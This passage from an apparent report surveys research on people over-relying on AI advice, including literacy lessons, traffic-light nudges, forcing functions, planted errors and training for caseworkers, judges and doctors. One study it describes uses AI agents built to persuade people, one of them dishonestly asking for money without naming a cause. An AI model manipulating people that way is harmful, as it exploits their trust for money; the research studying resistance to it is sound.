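In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to a trained or an untrained group. The untrained group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, while the trained group read a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. Students spent an average of about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematical puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

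| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |

The fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance, but the fall for correct answers was statistically significant. So the text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them more discerning. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough measure of discernment, shrank from 25 points to about 14. But with so few students and only four puzzles of each kind, a useful effect could have gone unnoticed. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. One of those texts warned people that the AI would do worse on unfamiliar data, which is probably more useful than a general account of how AI works.

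The students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. An office that relied on feedback forms would have judged the lesson a success. For this reason, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) recommends measuring behaviour as well as self-reports. It found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in the short term.

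Medical students also have trouble knowing when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their diagnosis had improved. Since every student heard the lecture, we can't tell from this study whether it helped either.

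Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more active lesson, an online tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate examples of good answers, and choose between two replies according to a reward system's criteria. They also see how models learn stereotypes and persuasive techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or a video on the history of AI. Each person then dealt with an AI agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

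The role-play lowered an agent's odds of persuading someone by 42 per cent, although the confidence interval ran from almost no effect to a reduction of about two-thirds. If half of people would otherwise have agreed, this reduction would bring the share down to about 37 per cent.

The agents persuaded fewer people in all three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children, so much of the effect looks like general resistance. Fan and colleagues see signs of more selective resistance. Among those who paid, the role-play group gave the charity more on average than the video group ($71.81 against $62.54) and the dishonest agent less ($43.18 against $60.82). But the tutorial also affected who paid at all, so these averages compare different kinds of people. Resisting a sales pitch is also different from checking a recommendation, where the machine has nothing to gain and is usually right.

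### A warning from other machines

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tried changing what physicians saw, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a rating for each recommendation, colour-coded like a traffic light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

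The rating was the average of scores from three other language models made by different developers, so the physicians who saw the traffic light had information that the others lacked. If the light turned red for the flawed cases, a physician could have improved her score by following it, without looking more carefully at the patient's symptoms. The gain may therefore not reflect stronger human judgement.

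For patients this may not matter, because a correct diagnosis is just as useful whoever prompted it. But the lights can be wrong, just as the original advice can. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share some errors, in which case the light would be green even though the advice was wrong. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the lights as well. If scores fell to or below those of physicians without lights, the nudge had mostly shifted physicians' deference from one model to several. Researchers could also test the accuracy figure and the lights separately, which this trial did not do.

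### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers have also borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses interrupt habitual thinking. These functions make people think before they can accept advice. In the most common version, people record their own decision before they see the machine's.

The best-known evidence for forcing functions comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. They mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thought (those with a high "need for cognition"), so the people who most need prompting may benefit least. Participants also tended to dislike the versions that worked best, which matters in an office where staff can bypass a tiresome screen.

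The best evidence against forcing functions comes from a decision closer to a caseworker's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three different forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

The question people have to answer also makes a difference. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use AI for writing tasks, such as a report on a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say how the result would differ if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced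 overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Combining the two questions didn't help. Yet participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by asking users what they like.

Deciding first may make people too attached to their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when the two differed, even after accounting for which answers were right. Sticking with a confident answer is sensible if confident people are usually right, but a caseworker who is confidently wrong about a hostel could be harder to correct once she has written her decision down. The analysis covered only 27 people, all of whom answered first, so it can't show that answering first caused the attachment.

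Having caseworkers decide before they see the algorithm's recommendation probably appeals to a benefits office mainly because it keeps them in practice. It also leaves a record of their independent judgement. But it takes longer, and caseworkers who are allowed 11 minutes a file are unlikely to give the extra step much thought.

### Explanations and evidence

Explanations often make people trust an answer more even when it is wrong, although in principle a bad reason should alert them to the mistake. In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased trust in a chatbot's right and wrong answers alike, while links to sources had a more balanced effect. The 2025 paper also reports a study in which people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, they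 ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 instances.

The best result in favour of explanations comes from five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* summarises. Explanations reduced overreliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation such as "Eleven other people claim from this address" meets that condition because a caseworker can look the address up, but a list of forty weighted variables does not.

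*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations alongside another way of making AI advice more transparent. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the written specifications, which could differ. Half of each group also received explanations.

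| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display made more correct decisions, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more often. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 per cent, higher than any group scored. The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to override wrong advice. Explanations improved accuracy slightly but had no clear effect on how often people overrode wrong advice.

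Mishra and colleagues expected disagreement between the photographs and the specifications to make people more cautious. It didn't change what people did, but agreement persuaded them. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. In many real systems it is some evidence, so relying on it might do less harm there. The result still counts against the idea that showing people more of a machine's workings will make its errors easier to see.

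Another approach is to show people the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, an AI system's verdict on each and two documents they could open on the same screen. People could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, so they told them apart fairly well. Some also got an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, but neither explanation changed how often people relied on the verdict.

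About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that offered links to outside sources, people clicked on at least one link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Convenience probably explains part of the difference. People checked less of the evidence when they were also given an explanation, opening all of the documents a little over half of the time, compared with 83 per cent without one. Some participants read the evidence but didn't weigh it well, finding documents more credible simply because they contained statistics.

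Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so the results can't show that the documents caused the good discrimination. They are still a reasonable argument for showing a caseworker the tenancy record and the claimant's note before, or instead of, the word "refuse".

### Planted errors and rewards

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A benefits office could similarly plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and remove them before they affected anyone.

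Planted errors are meant to help because people miss things they rarely encounter. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when the targets became rare again. The researchers concluded that rarity had made people less willing to report a target, without making them less able to see one. Planted errors may therefore make a caseworker readier to object in general, including to correct recommendations.

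Noticing an error helps only if the reviewer acts on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors and 29 per cent of the smallest. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21 per cent) than after seeing a correct rating (17 per cent). The experiment measured how well experts detect errors and didn't test whether planting errors keeps them alert.

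These figures can be used in the earlier formula for when review helps. If the experts had properly corrected everything they disagreed with, their review would have reduced errors only if the system was wrong more than about 19 per cent of the time.

Rewards can help too, as pay combined with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* points out that keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer. Suppose checking a file properly costs a caseworker effort that she values at *k*, a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, she catches a share *c* of the errors when she checks, and the office pays her a bonus *B* for each one. Checking is worth her while only if

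*e* × *c* × *B* > *k*, or equivalently *B* > *k* / (*e* × *c*).

If *k* is £1 and she catches half of the errors, the bonus has to exceed £40 when 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and £200 when 1 per cent are. Planting errors doesn't make the real ones cheaper to find, since the office has to pay for the planted ones too, but it lets the office see what she misses. The office should also penalise her for rejecting correct recommendations, because otherwise her best strategy is to challenge everything.

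Accountability can be a non-financial incentive. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't help. An office that appraises its caseworkers on files closed per day is holding them accountable for speed when it should be holding them accountable for accuracy.

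### Judging better alone

Most of these experiments last less than two hours and test people while the AI is still present, so they can't show whether a design makes people better or worse at the job after a year.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. If this also happens in offices, a short trial could favour the wrong design, because direct answers would save time in the first month but the loss of vigilance would become visible only when the software failed. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

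The timing of help may matter as well as its form. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study of people learning chess in which some could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the system decided when others got it. Those with help on demand learned less than half as much as the others. They knew they were relying on it too much, yet used it more and more. This suggests that awareness of the danger may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, although chess students who want to improve have different aims from caseworkers who want to clear a queue.

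| Measure | Follow advice less? | Tell good advice from bad? | Judge better alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short literacy lessons | Sometimes, including good advice | Mixed results | Not tested |
| Role-playing a model's training | Yes, for persuasion | Unclear | Not tested |
| Warnings from other models | Unclear | Yes, while the warnings are there | Not tested |
| Deciding first and other forcing functions | Often, but not in psychiatric risk decisions | Unclear | Plausible, because people keep practising |
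| Evidence on the same screen | Unclear | Promising, but without a comparison group | Not tested |
| Explanations | No, often the reverse | Only where checking is easy | Not tested |
| Separate verdicts from each source | No, the reverse | No | Not tested |
| Planted errors with feedback | Probably | Little sign of it | Not tested |
| Pay with feedback | Yes, for wrong advice | Probably | Not tested |
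| Help that the system rations | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, compared with help on demand, in chess |

All of this research also requires a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that overreliance is harder to detect in ethical judgements, which have no clear benchmark. Researchers can plant a wrong diagnosis, but planting a wrong answer about whether an office should forgive a late report requires people to agree on the right one first. Researchers could still test moral attention by counting how many caseworkers notice a detail like the sold phone under each design.

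## How professional education in AI ethics could be organised

Most university courses in AI ethics are for people who will build, audit or regulate AI systems. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) describes a common division called the BAG model (Build, Assess, Govern), in which engineering students learn to implement systems, social science students examine their effects on society and law students learn to regulate them. Weuts and colleagues complain that these groups hardly learn from each other. The model also leaves out people who only use the systems. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis, a judge with a risk score, an accountant, a bank manager, an army officer and a benefits caseworker all act on machine output, and few of them will take such a course.

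General courses in AI ethics might not help caseworkers much. A caseworker can't retrain a model or choose its measure of fairness, and a seminar on responsibility gaps won't teach her that the software misreads hostels. She needs moral attention, knowledge of how the system fails and the other capacities of a good reviewer, as they apply to her own kind of case.

Employers often rely on such people without preparing them. According to a public algorithm register, the decision-support tool Avola leaves the final decision to caseworkers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) warns that caseworkers may rely on it too much because it seems to simply apply the law, even though it is their job to recognise its errors. In Allegheny County, child-welfare staff did catch many wrong risk scores, but *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022)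 reports that they had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it. Judges may be no better prepared. In a UNESCO survey cited in Apeejay News' *UNESCO's AI & the Rule of Law Toolkit*, 44 per cent of judges used tools such as ChatGPT at work, but only 9 per cent had formal AI training.

Training for these professions could follow any of four models, or a mixture.

| Model | Aim | Teacher | Method | Assessment | Example |
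|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and compliance | People know what the law and their professional code require | An outside expert or compliance staff | Online module or lectures | Completion record or quiz | Accountants in England and Wales |
| Ethics in the profession's own courses | People see ethical problems as part of the job | The profession's usual teachers | Cases within core subjects | Ordinary coursework and exams | Officer cadets at West Point |
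| Facilitated case discussion | People examine how they and their colleagues judge | A trained facilitator | A group works through one real experience | Usually none | Staff of a Dutch bank |
| Supervised practice | People judge well with the machine and without it | An experienced practitioner | People decide cases alone, then with the machine, then get feedback | Decisions and reasons on new cases | American medical students |

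### Rules and codes

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) asked Christopher Cowton, an emeritus professor known for his work on business ethics, to write a module on AI ethics. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, Cowton had read nothing about AI more recent than Weizenbaum's early work on ELIZA. He caught up by reading and by holding four roundtables with accountants and AI experts.

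The module came out in January 2025. It briefly introduces AI, then covers risks such as bias, invented output, sensitive data and security. Accountants apply the five principles of ICAEW's existing code to a case about an AI system that detects fraud. Cowton thinks the principles are abstract enough to cover AI, and that people can deal with many of the risks through "just good AI practice".

Nearly 19,000 members, about 14 per cent of the institute's membership, had completed the module by April 2026, and their feedback was very positive. No other programme described here reached nearly as many people. But completion numbers and feedback don't measure whether accountants now catch more errors. People can feel better informed without getting better at judging a machine's answers, as happened with the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT.

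Courses for judges vary in how much contact they offer with teachers. In 2026, UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched a free online course on AI in legal research, evidence analysis and sentencing (Pingen, 2026, *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*). The Council of Europe (2026) runs a course on AI and human rights for judges and prosecutors in Ukraine. For three months, participants have two tutors, one of them a serving appeal judge. A judge with a tutor can ask about a case that the course doesn't cover. But tutoring and face-to-face teaching reach fewer people. For example, UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a three-day training in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 countries.

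Compulsory continuing education is probably the easiest way to reach people already in practice. Nearly every jurisdiction that licenses social workers requires it, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Benefits caseworkers usually need no licence, so their training depends on what their employer chooses to provide.

The Federal District of Brazil offers its civil servants a course on the techniques, risks and uses of AI. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes how one unit based a procedure on the course. Staff put a legal question to the AI system without personal details, then add the facts of the case outside the tool. The responsible official reviews every document and the head of the unit signs it off. The unit reported no problems with AI, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since people can't report errors they overlooked.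 The procedure does at least give staff a way to apply what they learned.

Another weakness of rules is that people may not consult them when they are unsure. Griffin and two co-authors interviewed 40 AI developers for *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024). Twenty-seven had been unsure in the previous five years what the ethical thing to do was. When asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 of the 40 mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although nearly 100 exist for AI. Accountants may use theirs more, because their institute can discipline them. Even so, a compliance course should probably also cover whom to ask for help.

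### Ethics inside the profession's own courses

The best-known evidence for building ethics into a profession's core courses comes from engineering. Erin Cech, a sociologist, and Cynthia Finelli, a professor of engineering, surveyed over 500 practising American engineers for *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024). Those whose engineering classes had included training in their responsibilities to the public were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one. Such training in other parts of college, at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. Nearly a third of the engineers had never received any.

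In The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Cech and a doctoral student write that trained engineers were 30 per cent more likely than untrained ones to have noticed a problem and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. These are relative differences, so if 20 in 100 untrained engineers had noticed a problem, for example, 26 in 100 trained engineers would have.

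Cech's explanation, in the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), is that engineering students learn early that technical classes are the ones that count, so an ethical question seems more important to them in a circuits class than in a separate ethics class. Employers have reasons not to teach people to question the company's work. But when Finelli taught a circuits class about the conflict minerals used in capacitors, some students told her that this was not the place for it.

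The survey shows a correlation, which could have several other explanations. Students who already cared about ethics may have paid more attention in class, remembered it better and been more willing to act later. Engineers who reported more ethical problems may have worked for worse employers. Respondents also described their own training, in some cases long after it happened.

Cech, Finelli and two colleagues tried to avoid one of these problems in an earlier survey, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*. People's experience of real dilemmas may affect how they remember their training, so the researchers gave 120 engineers an imaginary dilemma in which a supervisor had falsified data about a phone camera. Engineers who remembered being trained were less likely to call the matter irrelevant to their work and less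 likely to feel uncomfortable about reporting it. But the training was still self-reported, and it is much easier to say you would report a supervisor than to do it.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside engineering. Engineers spend years in a degree programme and then design things, while a caseworker may have no professional degree and uses a tool that somebody else designed. If training at work has very little effect, that is a problem for a benefits office, which can't train its staff anywhere else. However, the survey covered whatever training employers provided. If that was mostly short modules on company rules, better training could have a larger effect.

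A study of officer cadets is closer to the reviewer's situation. At West Point, the US Army's academy, all cadets learn the basics of AI and its responsible use. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

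Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public sample did so in 9.0 per cent. Cadets also paid more attention to how well their adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that testing had been extensive and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still under way. The public sample changed their answer about equally often in the two cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

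Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove West Point's teaching caused the difference. The public sample took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, which may matter more. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer when an adviser disagrees. The cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they could recognise the aircraft, in which case a caseworker would gain more from a morning spent on tenancy law than on neural networks.

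### Two and a half hours on one telephone call

*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, by Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, examines a structured discussion at a Dutch bank, in the department that monitors transactions for fraud and terrorist financing. A professional facilitator from outside the bank led the discussion among four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert.

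A Socratic dialogue of this kind starts with a question that facts and law can't settle. The bank's staff chose "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" Each participant then described a real experience in which they had not known what to do, and the group voted for one to examine.

They chose a telephone call that one of the legal specialists had taken in an earlier job at a bank. The caller, whose account was frozen, had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. The bank's procedure required the specialist to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer her to the department that handled such cases. The caller's explanation sounded plausible and the specialist felt very uncomfortable, but a manager confirmed the instruction. The specialist later learned that the caller had done nothing wrong.

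The group questioned the employee about what had happened, without giving opinions or advice, until it had identified the most difficult moment. Some found this hard, and the facilitator cut off questions that began "Don't you think that...?" Everyone then said what they would have felt, thought and done at that moment. One data scientist would have understood why the case needed investigating and would not have felt so bad about it. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to know how often it was wrong.

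The dialogue ended with general statements drawn from the case, and participants were free to disagree. One statement was that empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal, and another was that staff should keep empathy to a minimum and allow it only when the machine is uncertain. The group agreed on an obligation to protect human dignity. Wilders and colleagues admit that this obligation may have seemed obvious beforehand, but argue that participants better understood afterwards what it required in their own work.

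Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue helped to cultivate practical wisdom and fortitude, the strength to voice ethical concerns under pressure. Their evidence for this is thin, because they relied on a note-taker's minutes from one session with seven people and didn't measure anyone's judgement before or afterwards. The participants didn't describe what they were doing in terms of virtues, so this interpretation is the researchers' own. Speaking up when a facilitator has invited everyone to also takes less fortitude than contradicting a manager during a call.

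The study shows that colleagues can react very differently to the same case, which they may never discover if they discuss only procedures. The method may also suit cases that have no answer key. But it takes a lot of staff time, and it could not have helped the employee who took the call. That employee had noticed the problem and consulted a manager, but the procedure still allowed no discretion. Wilders and colleagues acknowledge that dialogue can't remove such barriers. They suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that people speak freely, but somebody then has to tell those managers what their staff said.

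### Practice with and without the machine

The 2026 exercise in which medical students diagnosed a case before and after consulting a chatbot is a simple version of this model. The students ranked the possible diagnoses both times in a web application built for the purpose, and Hayden and colleagues scored the rankings against criteria they had set in advance.

Students who did worst on their own improved most after using the AI. Part of that improvement was probably regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next, and no group reassessed the case without AI for comparison. The exercise is still promising for teaching because it records what each student thought before and after using the AI. Teachers can use that record to show students where the AI misled them, a kind of faculty debriefing that Hayden and colleagues recommend.

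Practice of this sort probably has to continue through a career. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) propose different exercises for each stage of medical training. Students would look for the flaws in an AI-generated list of diagnoses, some of which would be plausible but inconsistent with how the body works. Junior doctors would explain their own reasoning to a supervisor before seeing the AI's. Teachers would assess students partly through oral presentations, which make it harder for students to pass off a chatbot's reasoning as their own. These proposals come from a review of the literature, and nobody seems to have compared them with ordinary teaching.

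Medical cases usually have a correct diagnosis, but a decision about whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment often has no answer that everyone accepts. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, therefore tried to teach people to compare an AI prediction with information that the model doesn't have. In a randomised online experiment with nothing at stake, beginners practised screening maltreatment reports with the help of AI predictions. They came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers did, and explained their decisions with details from the written case account, which the model had not seen.

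Teaching beginners to judge as experienced workers do is a reasonable goal when there are no known correct answers, but matching those workers doesn't prove that a beginner has good judgement. If experienced staff are too suspicious of certain families, beginners could learn the same suspicion.

### Replacing the junior work

Supervised practice used to happen without anyone planning it, because junior staff handled simple cases and senior colleagues corrected their mistakes. A partner at the consultancy KPMG in India argues in Business Today (2026), as do Tomašev and colleagues, that companies often automate these simple cases first. A team that used to review 50 decisions a day may also soon face 500, which would leave senior staff little time to correct junior colleagues.

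In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a trial in which medical students used software that drafts notes, 10 of 47 students said the software might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note. Writing notes also teaches students to organise a case, even though it looks like a chore.

The KPMG partner proposes four replacements for the lost apprenticeship:

- rotations in which staff do the work by hand;
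- shadow reviews, in which staff review cases alongside the AI;
- libraries of past cases with planted errors, for safe practice;
- a proper career for reviewers, with credentials and routes into senior jobs.

All four are sensible, but none has much evidence behind it yet. Rotations come closest to the practice that Vallor thinks moral skill depends on, but they are slow. Suppose six trainees in a benefits office work without the algorithm's recommendations one day a week, and each closes 25 files that day instead of 40. The office then closes 90 fewer files a week, equal to a little over two days of one caseworker's work. That seems acceptable, but a manager with a backlog will be tempted to cancel the rotations.

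The partner also suggests that experienced professionals whose jobs AI is changing could be the first reviewers. This would preserve their knowledge only until they retire, unless they spend some of their time teaching. Employers may also be reluctant to pay for years of training if a competitor can then hire the person they trained. Professional bodies could reduce that problem by requiring every trainee to decide a minimum number of cases unaided, just as pilots need a minimum number of flying hours.

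### A day for caseworkers

The following one-day session is an untested illustration that combines elements of the programmes above. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) recommend deciding first what people should be able to do after training, then how to measure it, and then how to teach it. After this session, caseworkers should reject more of the software's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its correct ones, and be able to name the fact that decided each case.

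Ten caseworkers attend at a time. An experienced colleague teaches them, an outside facilitator leads the discussion, and their managers stay away until the end.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9.30 | Each caseworker decides ten short files with recommendations, at six minutes a file |
| 10.45 | The trainer explains the answers and which documents the software can't read; caseworkers guess its recommendation on five more files and check |
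| 11.45 | On four new files, they write down a decision, see the recommendation, decide again and hear the outcome |
| 13.30 | The group discusses one real experience |
| 15.45 | Each caseworker decides ten new files with recommendations |
| 16.45 | A manager joins, and the group lists what the office should change |

The files come from old claims with the personal details changed. Of the first ten recommendations, four are wrong:

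| The software recommends | What a caseworker can find in the file |
|---|---|
| Refuse, because income is too high | The £2,400 that the software counted as wages was an insurance payment for a burst pipe |
| Refuse, because the claimant missed a telephone interview | A note says that he is deaf and had asked for letters |
| Pay | The tenancy agreement gives one rent on the first page and another on the third |
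| Pay, with an amount for a child | The software has confused two people with the same name, and the child belongs to the other one |

Two of these errors would hurt an honest claimant and two would overpay someone, so caseworkers can't do well just by being always generous or always strict. Some of the six correct recommendations should look wrong at first, such as refusing a claimant who writes a moving letter but has savings above the legal limit.

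When a caseworker and the software disagree on the late-morning files, the trainer could use the four steps in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026), a framework for health education: surface the disagreement, explore it, evaluate it and decide. The afternoon discussion follows the bank's method. Someone describes a claim that troubled them, and after establishing the facts, the group considers these questions:

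- What would you have felt, thought and done when the recommendation appeared?
- Which facts about the claimant mattered, and where in the file were they?
- What could you honestly have told the claimant about the reason for the decision?
- What did you need in order to act differently, and who could have given it to you?

If nobody offers a case, the facilitator can use the case of the claimant who reported a new job three weeks late because her son was in hospital. That case has no official answer, so it shouldn't count towards anyone's score.

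The trainer measures success by comparing decisions on the morning's ten files with decisions on the afternoon's. Two sessions would produce 200 decisions in each round, 80 on wrong recommendations and 120 on correct ones. The invented results below show why both kinds of decision matter.

| | Morning | Afternoon, if judgement improves | Afternoon, if suspicion grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 80) | 24 | 44 | 40 |
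| Correct recommendations rejected (of 120) | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| Acceptance of correct minus acceptance of wrong | 25 points | 49 points | 25 points |

In the last column, caseworkers catch 16 more errors than in the morning but also reject 24 more correct recommendations. The middle column is a clear success, but by the earlier formula for when review helps, the caseworkers in it would still reduce the number of errors only if the software was wrong more than about 10 per cent of the time. If it was wrong 5 per cent of the time, they could reject at most three of the 120 correct recommendations and still reduce errors. An office with accurate software should therefore spend as much of the day teaching caseworkers when to accept a recommendation as when to reject it.

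The trainer should also read the reasons caseworkers give for their decisions. A caseworker who rejects the decision to refuse the deaf man because "the score looked odd" has the right answer but has missed what mattered about him.

The afternoon scores will overstate the session's effect, because people who have just spent a day on planted errors will check more carefully than they do during normal work. For a better test, the office could choose at random which caseworkers attend first. Three months after the session, it could plant a few wrong recommendations in everyone's normal queue and correct them before they affect a claim. If those who had attended did no better than those still waiting, the office would have detected no lasting effect.

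In the last half hour, the group might ask for more than 11 minutes on files with a free-text note, or for permission to rebook a missed interview without a supervisor's code. The manager should have to answer in writing within a fortnight. Otherwise caseworkers may notice more problems but, like the bank employee on the telephone, still be unable to do anything about them.

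## How citizens could learn and deliberate about delegated decisions

The man in the hostel was better placed than any caseworker to spot the software's mistake, because he knew the other eleven people at his address were strangers. But he could only have pointed it out if he had known that the address counted against him. Teaching the public about AI might help people in his position, but most of what governments and universities now offer is meant to help people use AI well themselves.

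### Using, contesting and deciding

A citizen may want to use AI competently, contest a decision that an office made about her with an algorithm's help, or have a say in where public bodies may automate. These aims require quite different knowledge.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit needs to know that a fluent answer can be wrong, how to check it against the official rules, and which personal details to leave out. If she doesn't trust the chatbot, she can call an adviser instead.

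A claimant can't opt out of the benefits office's software. To contest a refusal, she has to know which facts it was based on, which of them are wrong, whom to tell and by when. In Britain she usually has a month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider, and she must do this before she can appeal to a tribunal. She hardly needs to know how a neural network works. The woman in the Robodebt example needed only her old payslips and the knowledge that the method spread her yearly income evenly across every fortnight.

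Deciding where to allow automation takes some arithmetic and a view about what matters. Suppose that 3 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is

(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 0.20.

A model that catches 80 per cent of fraud could still flag four honest people for every fraudster. That may be acceptable if flagged people wait an extra day, but not if they lose a month's income.

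Citizens also need to know what makes human review work, and their intuitions about this may mislead them. The Norwegian research project fAIrgov has surveyed attitudes to AI in government since 2018. Its conference page *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) summarises experiments in which people tended to think officials' technical expertise mattered less when the officials used AI. The evidence on catching errors suggests the opposite, since people who knew the work were often the best at resisting bad advice.

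### What schools are starting to teach

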